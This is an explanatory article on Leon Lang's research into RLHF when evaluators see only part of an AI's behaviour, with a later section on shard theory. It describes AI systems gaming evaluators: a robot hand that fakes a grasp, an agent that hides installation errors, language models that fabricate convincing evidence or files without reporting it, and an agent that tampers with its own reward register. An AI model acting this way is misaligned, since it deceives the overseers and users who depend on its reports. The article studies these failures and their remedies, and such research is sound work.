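# Leon Lang on partial observability in RLHF, shard theory and natural abstractions

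## Leon Lang's work and how an AI learns goals from human comparisons

Leon Lang is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Much of his technical work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. He studies what goes wrong when those people see only part of what the AI does. In 2023 he analysed shard theory, an account of how trained agents come to have values, and co-wrote a critique of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, summaries of the world that many different minds would learn to use.

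Lang studied mathematics at Heidelberg and Bonn, took a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam, and began a doctorate there in 2020. His early papers were on information theory and on equivariant deep learning, which builds symmetries such as rotation into neural networks. In Berkeley, he spent the winter of 2022–23 on SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and then four months at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A grant from the funder Open Philanthropy let him move his doctorate from information theory to alignment. The university awarded the degree on 2 February 2026. His thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026), covers both subjects. By mid-2026 Lang was Head of Curriculum Development at Iliad, an organisation for mathematical alignment research, and was responsible for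 the content of its month-long course.

### States, policies and returns

People often find it much easier to say which of two attempts was better than to write down a formula for what they want from an AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked non-experts to choose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, inferred a goal from many such choices, and trained the agent to pursue it. The method worked on Atari games and simulated walking robots, with feedback on about 0.1% of what the agent did. Developers later used variants of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

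The theory describes the AI's environment as a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The first state is random. At each step, the AI chooses an action according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The current state and action then determine the probabilities of the next state. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps T, producing a state sequence s = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T).

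Each state has a reward R, a number for how good the evaluator finds it. The return of a sequence is the total:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over the sequences that π produces. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J.

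For a chatbot, this framework reduces to a single step, with the user's prompt as the state and the reply as the action. Lang keeps the general version because he expects the greatest risks to come from systems that act over many steps in complex environments.

### From choices back to the return

Nobody can hand the reward function to the computer, so the trainers have to infer it from choices. For that they need a model of the person choosing. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational evaluator, who picks the better option more often the larger its advantage, but not always. Shown two sequences s and s′, this person picks s with probability

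P(s over s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, and the positive number β sets how sensitive the evaluator is to differences between sequences. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses a sequence 50% of the time if the two are equally good, 73% of the time if it has an advantage of 1, and 95% of the time if it has an advantage of 3.

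The mistakes are useful here. An evaluator who never erred would reveal the order of the sequences and nothing about the distances between them, whereas the frequency of errors carries exactly that information. Suppose the evaluator sees everything and the trainers can collect unlimited choices, so that they learn the exact probability p with which s beats s′. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so they can run it backwards:

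G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

If an evaluator with β = 1 prefers s to s′ 88% of the time, the return of s is higher by about 2. The trainers can pick one sequence as a reference and compare all the others with it. This gives them every return relative to the reference, so they know the function G up to one unknown constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from this result and credit it to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

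The missing constant does no harm. Adding c to every return adds c to the average return of every policy, since the probabilities of the sequences sum to 1. The ranking of policies stays as it was, and so does the best policy. (Not knowing β would be harmless for a similar reason: it stretches all the differences by the same positive factor.)

Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. Suppose a robot must pass once through a hall and once through a kitchen in every episode, with no discounting. A reward of 1 for the hall produces the same returns as a reward of 1 for the kitchen, so no comparison of sequences can tell the two rewards apart. This makes no difference when finding the best policy in that building, because J depends on R only through G. It would matter if someone reused the learned reward in a building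 where the robot could skip the hall.

### Five assumptions about the evaluator

So under ideal conditions RLHF does find the right goal. The conditions are demanding, though. Lang published a companion post to the 2024 paper in October of that year. He lists five assumptions about the people who give the feedback:

1. Their preferences come from a reward function. Lang calls this a strong assumption, since real people judge by complicated learned rules of thumb and by instructions from AI companies.
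2. Different evaluators use the same reward function. He finds this one somewhat reasonable, because companies probably train evaluators towards similar preferences, for instance by asking them to follow a written specification.
3. They are Boltzmann-rational. Real people are not.
4. They are competent to judge what the AI did, which becomes harder as the tasks become more complex.
5. They observe the entire state sequence.

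The 2024 paper drops the fifth assumption and keeps the other four. This is a sensible way to isolate a cause. The guarantee holds under all five assumptions, so any failure after the change must come from the missing observations. The choice also limits the paper to evaluators whose log is incomplete, whom even unlimited time and skill might not help. It doesn't cover evaluators who have the full log but lack the time or skill to understand it, because they violate the fourth assumption.

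Lang and colleagues keep the third assumption as an optimistic simplification, although everyone agrees it is false. They expect the trouble with real evaluators to be at least as bad, but they do not prove this. The simplification suits a paper about failures, because carelessness cannot explain a failure that occurs with an idealised evaluator. In teaching, Lang treats the assumption as substantial. The reward-learning module described by Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (2026) derives the guarantee for RLHF from Boltzmann rationality and then covers how real people depart from it.

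### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

All five assumptions concern people, but the guarantee also requires the learning algorithm to reproduce the evaluators' choice probabilities from a realistic amount of data. In practice, trainers fit a neural network, the reward model, to a finite set of comparisons and then optimise a policy against that model. Low error on the comparisons seems like a reason to trust the policy.

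Lukas Fluri and Lang, joint first authors of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), showed with their colleagues that a reward model can have a low error on its training data while the policy optimised against it has significant regret, meaning that the policy's true value falls well short of the best achievable. Lang summarises the result in *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*. It happens because of distribution shift, since optimisation changes the policy and so produces behaviour that differs from the behaviour in the training data.

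A made-up example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose one harmful behaviour makes up one in ten thousand training examples, and the reward model scores it 100 points too high but scores everything else correctly. The average error on the training data is then only 0.01 points. But if the extra 100 points give the harmful behaviour the highest score, the optimised policy will produce it every time, and the average error on its outputs will be 100 points.

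DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a similar problem in early experiments. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent kept exploring and reached situations that nobody had rated. The reward predictor could score these too high, and in one game the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point. Since the problem arose when the feedback stopped, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes might reduce it.

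Missing observations are a different kind of problem that more comparisons of the same kind do not solve. Lang stresses in the thesis that the failures he derives from partial observability occur even without approximation errors.

### An evaluator who sees only part

The standard illustration is a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball while evaluators watched through a camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the robot placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved of what they saw, and the training, working as designed, reinforced that behavior.

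Lang and colleagues model such cases by adding observations to the Markov decision process. The AI sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only an observation of each state. Over an episode, these observations form a sequence o, and several different state sequences may produce the same o. The evaluator knows that the view is partial but cares about what actually happened, and so has to guess it from o.

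The belief matrix B records the guesses. It has a row for every observation sequence and a column for every state sequence, and the entry B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. Each row sums to 1. The beliefs may come from careful Bayesian reasoning, but none of the results require this. Faced with o, the evaluator works out an expected return, weighting the return of each possible state sequence by its probability:

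(B·G)(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The choices then follow the Boltzmann formula as before, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

Now suppose that the trainers run ordinary RLHF, whose mathematics presupposes an evaluator who sees everything. They invert the sigmoid in the usual way. If each state always gives the same observation, what they recover, up to a constant, is the observed return:

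G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Here O(s) is the observation sequence that s produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the sequences that a policy π produces. Davis Foote conjectured, and Lang proved, that with unlimited data the best policies under RLHF are those that maximise J_obs. Lang acknowledges a small gap in the argument. A reward model that adds up a score for each state may be unable to represent G_obs, because the evaluator's belief can depend on the whole observation sequence. He sets this aside for convenience and does not think it changes the basic picture.

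To illustrate the definitions with invented numbers, suppose a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. On camera, a grasp looks the same as a hand hovering in front of the ball. An evaluator who sees this image thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand has the ball.

| What happens | True return G | Camera picture | Observed return G_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
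|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | 10 | Hand over ball | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| The hand hovers in front of the ball | 0 | Hand over ball | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The hand visibly misses | 0 | Hand beside ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that tries to grasp the ball and succeeds 70% of the time has a true value J of 7 but a J_obs of 5.6. A policy that always hovers has a J of 0 but a J_obs of 8, so RLHF selects hovering. A more suspicious evaluator would not change this. If the picture of a hand over the ball convinces the evaluator with probability q instead of 80%, hovering has a J_obs of 10q and trying to grasp has a J_obs of 7q, so hovering scores higher for every q above zero.

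An evaluator who knew that this robot always hovers would give the picture no credit. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the environment works, but they call this case unrealistic. For other evaluators the two can differ, because a high J means that good sequences are likely to happen, and a high J_obs means that the evaluator is likely to believe they happened. In the example, the evaluator gives a successful grasp a probability of 80% when the robot hovers, though it never grasps anything, and an average of 56% when the robot actually tries, though it succeeds 70% of the time.

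The last two columns of the table contain the two errors that the rest of the analysis depends on. The overestimation error of a state sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. A policy's errors are the averages of these over the sequences it produces. If each of the AI's answers is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the evaluator is always certain, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the evaluator judges to be right.

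At least one of the two errors is zero for any given sequence, and their difference is exactly the gap between G_obs and G. On average, therefore:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + overestimation error − underestimation error

A policy's score is its true value, plus the amount by which evaluators overestimate it, minus the amount by which they underestimate it. Hovering scores 0 + 8 − 0 = 8, and trying honestly scores 7 + 0 − 1.4 = 5.6. A policy can thus raise its score without raising its true value, by making evaluators overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the harmful versions of these deceptive inflation and overjustification, respectively.

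The model is simplified so that observations depend on the state and never directly on the AI's actions. This excludes cases where an AI reports on its own work, such as an AI asset manager that assures its client of gains while the money is disappearing.

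## What goes wrong when evaluators see only part of what an AI does

Lang and colleagues work out what properties a policy must have if RLHF wrongly selects it. They use the identity J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻, where E⁺ is the policy's average overestimation error and E⁻ is its average underestimation error. They define two faults by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref.

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). Evaluators overestimate π more than the reference, and π scores better with them.
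- Overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). Evaluators underestimate π less than the reference, but π is truly worse.

Deceptive inflation is defined only in terms of errors and scores, so a policy can meet the definition without the AI wanting anyone to believe something false.

Overjustification is a fault even though the information is accurate, because providing it takes more time or other resources than the information is worth. The paper's example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

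### Why a wrong policy must have one of these faults

Davis Foote, who wrote the definitions with Scott Emmons, proved the paper's central result, Theorem 4.5. The theorem holds when each state always gives the same observation. If a policy π* maximises J but not J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, then relative to π*, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

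The proof takes a few lines. By assumption, J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*) and J(π_obs) < J(π*), so the gap J_obs − J is larger for π_obs than for π*. That gap equals E⁺ − E⁻ for every policy, and therefore:

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the left one is positive, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, meaning that evaluators overestimate it more than they do the optimal policy and its J_obs is higher. If the right one is positive, π_obs shows overjustification, meaning that evaluators underestimate it less than they do the optimal policy and its J is lower.

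The proof depends on the condition that π* does not also maximise J_obs. If the two policies tied on J_obs, π_obs could be worse than π* and more overestimated without meeting either definition. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this condition, which leaves a small gap.

Proposition 4.1 in the paper, Lang's result that RLHF maximises J_obs, connects the theorem to RLHF. The result extends to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang also found the first mathematical examples of both faults.

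*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as a bound. Moving from π* to π_obs must raise E⁺ − E⁻ by at least as much as it lowers the true value. Neither version predicts how often RLHF picks a wrong policy.

### Hiding errors in a software installation

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Evaluators see only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward. The agent can then stop, install CUDA with open logging, or install it with a suffix on the command that discards error messages. With open logging, success adds 10, while failure subtracts 5 and leaves an error message. With the suffix, success looks the same in the log, but failure leaves no trace there and subtracts a further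 1 because evaluators dislike hidden errors.

A log that doesn't mention CUDA is ambiguous. Either the agent stopped, for a return of 1, or it failed and hid the error, for a return of −5. Call the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure the suspicion, h. The evaluator then values the silent log at 1 − 6h. The paper's formulas give these results for two settings:

| Chance of success | Suspicion | Policy | True value J | Judged value J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
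|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Open logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Open logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors has a true expected value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. Evaluators judge it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, because they see a log with no errors when the installation fails. RLHF therefore selects hiding errors, an example of deceptive inflation, even though open logging is better, at 3.5.

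When the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop. But a suspicious evaluator mistakes the lack of log output for a cover-up and values stopping at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects attempting the installation with open logging, even though it will probably fail, only because the evaluator can see from the log that the agent hid nothing. This overjustification lowers the true value by 3.5.

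If evaluators are suspicious enough (h above 5/6), open logging scores better than hiding errors. But when the chance of success is below one third, stopping is best, and more suspicion only moves RLHF from hiding errors to logging them openly. RLHF never leads to stopping unless success is impossible, because hiding errors produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, and so scores higher.

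The problem also doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula. The robot hand that hovers in front of a ball has the same structure as an example in the paper's appendix, which lets evaluators choose in any way they like. If their choices favour the image of a hand over the ball, RLHF selects hovering, because it produces that image more reliably than actually grasping the ball does, and if they favour a visible miss, RLHF selects missing the ball.

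### What trainers could learn if they knew the evaluator's beliefs

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF assumes the evaluator sees everything. If the trainers instead know what the evaluator saw and know the belief matrix B exactly, they can use unlimited choices from the evaluator to work out B·G, the expected return of each observation sequence, up to a constant. Lang's Theorem 5.2 determines how much of the return function G they can recover from B·G.

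Two sets matter. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function on states into a return function on sequences. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that comes from some reward function. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every function on sequences whose expected value is zero for each observation sequence. By the theorem, a return function G̃ fits all the choices exactly when

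G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ and c is a constant.

Adding G′ doesn't change the returns the evaluator expects, and the constant cancels in every comparison. Conversely, if two return functions produce the same choices, the returns the evaluator expects under them differ only by a constant. Subtracting that constant from the difference between the two functions leaves an element of ker B, which is also in im Γ because both functions come from rewards. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity. Unlike adding a constant, adding an element of the ambiguity can change which policy is best.

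The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the suffix that discards errors. If an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two cases equally likely, raising the reward for success with the suffix from 10 to 20 and lowering the reward for open success from 10 to 0 leaves the average at 10. No other log involves either state, so every comparison comes out as before. But with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors is now worth 8 and open logging −1.5. The trainers could not tell from any amount of feedback which reward function was the real one.

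In a companion example with no ambiguity, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the reward but leaves no message by default, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. A failed one subtracts 1 and is always visible. The agent can also ask for verbose logging, which proves success but subtracts 1 because it annoys the evaluator.

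If the installation succeeds half the time, default logging is worth 2, verbose logging 1.5 and stopping 0, counting from the point where Python is in place. If the evaluator gives silent success only a 10% probability, they value the silent log at 0.5, and ordinary RLHF selects verbose logging. If they give it 90%, they value the silent log at 4.5, and RLHF selects stopping, because the agent gets credit for an installation it never tried.

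Trainers who know B can avoid both errors. The value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards of its states, and several unambiguous logs share states with the ambiguous one. The difference in value between doing nothing and failing immediately is the penalty for a failure. Adding that penalty back to the value of "Python, then failure" gives the value of "Python, then stop". The value of silent success is then the only unknown in the silent log, so the trainers can solve for it. They cannot do this in the CUDA example, because the two kinds of success occur in no other log.

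Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings, two for each example, using synthetic evaluators whose exact choice probabilities were available to the program. Ordinary RLHF selected a suboptimal policy in all four. A version with the correct B selected the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA setting with even odds and a suspicion of 0.5, it selected a policy that still hid errors. The theory explains the two NumPy successes, but it predicted ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and the paper attributes the one success there to luck.

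Using the correct B can even make things worse. In one of the appendix's examples, ordinary RLHF finds the best action, while some return functions that fit all the choices would lead to a bad one. Trainers would need another principle for choosing among these functions, such as acting cautiously when the functions rank actions differently.

Theorem 5.4, which Lang proved from an idea by Emmons, deals with errors in B itself. It applies only if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, the inferred return function G̃ satisfies

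‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where Q depends on B but not on ρ. Halving the error in B thus halves the bound. Q can be enormous, though, if B comes close to having an ambiguity, that is, if some large change in the returns would barely alter what evaluators expect.

### Where would B come from?

Trainers can't learn B from the same choices they use to infer G, as the CUDA example shows. If a hidden error carries a penalty r, the evaluator's suspicion h and the penalty affect the choices only through the product h(5 + r). This product is 3 for a suspicion of 0.5 with a penalty of 1, a suspicion of 0.6 with no penalty, or a suspicion of 0.3 with a penalty of 5. Evaluators with these three combinations would give identical feedback, yet at even odds the first prefers open logging to hiding by 0.5, the second is indifferent, and the third prefers it by 2.5. The trainers therefore need some outside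 information about what people believe.

Lang and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection, that people have no such matrix in their heads. People who read the log of a complex system form expectations about a few features they care about, such as whether the program works, rather than assigning a probability to every possible history of the system.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, rebuild the theory on such features. In their belief models, the function λ gives the true features of each state sequence, and the function ε gives the features the evaluator expects after seeing the observations. The return is a weighted sum of features, so trainers who knew both functions could use ε to fit the weights to the evaluator's choices, then apply those weights to the true features given by λ.

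Lang and Forré relax this demand with an idea they call covering. The trainers' own model, with functions λ̂ and ε̂, covers the evaluator's if a single linear map turns λ̂ into λ and ε̂ into ε. The trainers don't need to know this map, because any weighted sum of the evaluator's features is also a weighted sum of theirs. They can fit weights on ε̂ and apply them to λ̂, which gives the true return as long as their larger model leaves no ambiguity. Ordinary RLHF in effect assumes that the evaluator always perceives the true features. When that is false, the resulting model does not cover the evaluator's, and training recovers G_obs.

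Their preliminary proposal is to take both functions from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Its internal activations on the full record would serve as λ̂. Its activations on what the evaluator saw would serve as ε̂, after the model is adapted to mimic the evaluator. Without that adaptation, the model might detect a trick that fooled the evaluator, and ε̂ would then misrepresent the evaluator's beliefs. This is a much more plausible starting point than writing down B, but the difficulty is now in checking that the model covers human beliefs.

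A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) supports part of this picture. It found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences. However, B concerns what the agent has done rather than what it can do.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. If people readily accept the opposite choice as their own, their choices may not reflect a fixed return function, and then even a perfect B would not help. The finding does not prove this, since people might also miss swaps between texts they found about equally good. Wu also found that the reward signal halved only after one-sixth to one-third of the labels were corrupted, while the standard accuracy measure hardly changed. Trainers who rely on that measure could therefore overlook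 a lot of bad feedback.

### Evidence from language models

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the questions they used two reward models, a general one fitted to users' preferences between chatbots and one made for the task. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. RLHF raised approval much more than correctness:

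| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness does not explain the change.

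Lang connects these false-positive rates to the theory by noting that, when answers are simply right or wrong and evaluators are always certain, the false-positive rate is E⁺ divided by the share of answers that are wrong. If approval rises and accuracy does not, it follows arithmetically that evaluators are approving more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones, so the informative result of Wen and colleagues' experiment is that accuracy did not rise. They found that evaluators approved more wrong answers, and Lang expects that a study with more models and tasks would eventually also find evaluators rejecting fewer right ones.

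*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Carroll, disputes part of the earlier paper's evidence. Fluri is also Lang's co-author on the errors of learned reward models. The three examined the code and report that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The model in training saw only the opening of the passage, which left roughly 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. It had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it learned to be persuasive instead.

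Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. With a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but perhaps not why accuracy originally fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two settings. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

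*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen's team defends the design. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. This makes the experiment a fair illustration of Lang's theory, in which the judge sees an argument but not the facts that make it true. But the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where trainers would normally supply the passage.

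Guo, Liu and colleagues later tested 11 popular language models as agents on tasks with obstacles, in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025). The models typically guessed results, switched to other sources of information or fabricated files, and did not report it. Instructions against this helped only a little. The behaviour closely resembles the hidden installation error, but the study measured finished models and did not test whether feedback from evaluators who saw only part of the models' work had caused it.

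Li and colleagues do blame the partial view, and they tested a remedy. They object that hand-written belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks, so they give the missing information to a second AI. This monitor reads everything the agent did and tries to expose deception, and a verifier checks its accusations and penalises the agent for those it confirms. In theory, the agent does better by being honest if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from the evaluators' errors. On models of four to eight billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by 39.8% at completing a shopping task without deception. It needs a complete record of the agent's actions, so it suits cases where one exists and the evaluators have not read it.

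## Shard theory separated into ten claims

Lang's theorems about RLHF describe the policies that score best with evaluators, but not what an agent ends up caring about when training stops short of the best score. Shard theory is an attempt to explain that, for people as well as AIs. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), developed it in 2022. In their view, reward strengthens the computations that came before it, rather than becoming the goal that trained agents pursue. These computations build up into shards. A shard is a set of computations that is active in particular contexts and helped the agent reach reward in the past.

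CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives friendship as an example. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell the joke. After many such moments, the person has a "friendship shard" that influences later decisions. When Filan (2023) interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP, one question was whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise a single goal or have a jumble of desires like the friendship shard.

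In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), Lang argues that asking whether one agrees with shard theory is confused, because he sees it as a set of related claims that people should judge one at a time. Six of his ten claims do not need the notion of a shard.

| Claim | Needs shards? | Lang's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People learn most of their complex values within their lifetime | No | Tentatively agrees |
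| Alignment researchers should study how people get their values | No | Agrees |
| The whole training process, not the reward function alone, determines an agent's behaviour | No | Agrees |
| Rewards are tools for shaping an agent, not goals for it to maximise | No | Undecided |
| Training creates actors, not graders | No | Undecided |
| Advanced AI may not reason about outcomes in the simple way people often assume | No | Undecided |
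| Shards are sets of context-dependent computations that helped reach reward in the past | Yes | Tentatively agrees |
| Shards are mostly inactive, and influence decisions separately when active | Yes | Undecided |
| Shards use a model of the world to pursue coherent plans together | Yes | Undecided |
| Late in training, shards may settle on a single utility function | Yes | Undecided |

### Do people learn their values?

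People value many things that did not exist while humans were evolving, such as photographs of their own past. Turner and Pope conclude that genes do not encode such values directly. Genes supply reward circuits, mostly in the brain stem, and each person learns values from the signals these circuits send.

Lang agrees only tentatively, because he is not a neuroscientist and because evolution may have built "hacks" into the brain's learning that would be hard to reproduce in a machine. Such hacks would also limit how much AI researchers could learn from people. Pope guessed that human learning provides 60% of the available evidence on how an agent's goals relate to the signal that trained it. Lang wants more people to study human learning, but expects a general theory of learning and targeted machine-learning experiments to become a considerably larger source of evidence.

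The best-known objection comes from behaviour genetics. In an October 2022 critique listed in LessWrong's *Shard Theory* index, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that many human values are highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain much of the variation between people, and that this contradicts the theory. But heritability alone does not refute it. If genes make one person's brain give more reward for company than another's, both people may learn to value friendship from scratch, and the difference in how sociable they become will still be partly genetic.

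Miller's evidence that genes influence the structure of the cortex is harder to reconcile with shard theory, because Turner and Pope assume that most of the brain's circuits start out random. One of the theory's proponents replied that Miller had misunderstood this assumption, which is about local wiring. Genes could still fix much of the brain's large-scale layout.

### Why the reward function is not the whole story

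Turner's slogan is that reward is not the optimization target. The reason is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a simple version, after the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm changes the parameters θ of its neural network by

Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, A measures how much better things went than expected, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Reward enters only through A, which scales the update for an action the agent took. If the agent never tries a highly rewarding action, the reward for that action cannot shape the agent. The result therefore also depends on the initial parameters, how the agent explores, the order of its tasks and the environment.

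Lang fully agrees with this claim, which also qualifies his later work on RLHF. In the software-installation example, an agent that never tried discarding error messages would get no direct reinforcement for doing so, no matter how well that policy would score.

But Lang adds that people can often restate older warnings in these terms. If training keeps raising an agent's reward, and tampering with the reward yields enormous reward, someone has to explain why training could not possibly find that behaviour. A commenter thought this was too strict a standard, because exploration is partly random and nobody can rule out an unlucky discovery. In the commenter's view, a good argument that such a discovery is very unlikely should be enough.

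Lang also describes how an agent might come to care about the place where its reward is stored:

1. Training brings it to a human-like level of general competence.
2. The training includes a strong bonus for exploring.
3. The agent learns to divide the world into many abstract concepts.
4. It understands that reinforcement learning is training it.
5. It thereby learns about its own reward register.
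6. The exploration bonus makes it curious about setting the register to a high value.
7. It is intelligent and powerful enough to do so.
8. Its curiosity suppresses the thought that the resulting update would change its goals.

The last step is necessary because an agent that cared about something else and foresaw the update would have a reason to leave the register alone. Lang finds the story plausible but notes that it needs all eight steps. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 17% chance. At 50% each, it would have a 0.4% chance. These numbers are invented and apply only to this route, and an agent might come to tamper in another way.

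### Actors and graders

In this debate, a grader is an evaluation inside an agent that the agent tries to maximise when choosing what to do. Such an agent would have a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, much as the hovering robot hand fooled its human evaluators. Turner and Pope claim that reinforcement learning by default creates actors, which carry out generalised versions of whatever led to reward before, rather than agents that try to maximise a grader's evaluation.

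Lang thinks this is about right for plain policy-gradient training. His counterexample is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and seems to search for actions it predicts will lead to a high value. He had looked at its equations only briefly. He also points to a model of the brain in which one part generates thoughts chosen to maximise an internal reward signal.

A commenter answered that using a grader is different from aiming to please it. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, grades positions while it searches for a move, but it considers things like putting pressure on the opponent's queen. An agent that aims to please its grader would think mainly about the grader. The commenter added that agents usually contain graders only because a designer put them there. A second commenter made a similar distinction and reported that Turner had only objected to agents whose picture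 of the world includes the grader and its grades. Lang replied that he had misunderstood Turner and basically agreed with the corrected claim, so the "undecided" in the table no longer quite describes his view.

The correction makes the claim easier to defend but weaker. A search that picks the plan with the highest predicted value tends to pick plans whose value the network overestimates, even if the agent has no concept of a grader.

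Lang was less sure what Turner and Pope believed about agents that reason from outcomes, so he sketched two extremes. In the first, training grows habits like a forest. Each trunk is an action that led directly to reward, and its branches are actions that led to states nearer the trunk. The agent does what is locally sensible without thinking about the final result. In the second, the agent predicts outcomes and searches for the best plan. Lang found it hard to see how policy-gradient training would improve this search instead of adding more habits. If training did improve the search, the agent might unlearn habits it no longer needed and keep only a few goals, and a small change in one goal could then alter its behaviour enormously.

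### A definition that is nearly a tautology

In the forest picture, a shard is all the computations that belong to one tree. Shards are defined as steering *toward* reward because the reward may come only after a long series of actions. They depend on context in that they become active in situations similar to those in which training strengthened them. They helped in the past but need not help now. For example, if the trainers switched to a reward function that never rewards anything, some algorithms would leave the policy unchanged, and the agent would carry on as before. Lang's other example is someone who learned early to seek out apples, later came to value art, and now buys paintings of apples.

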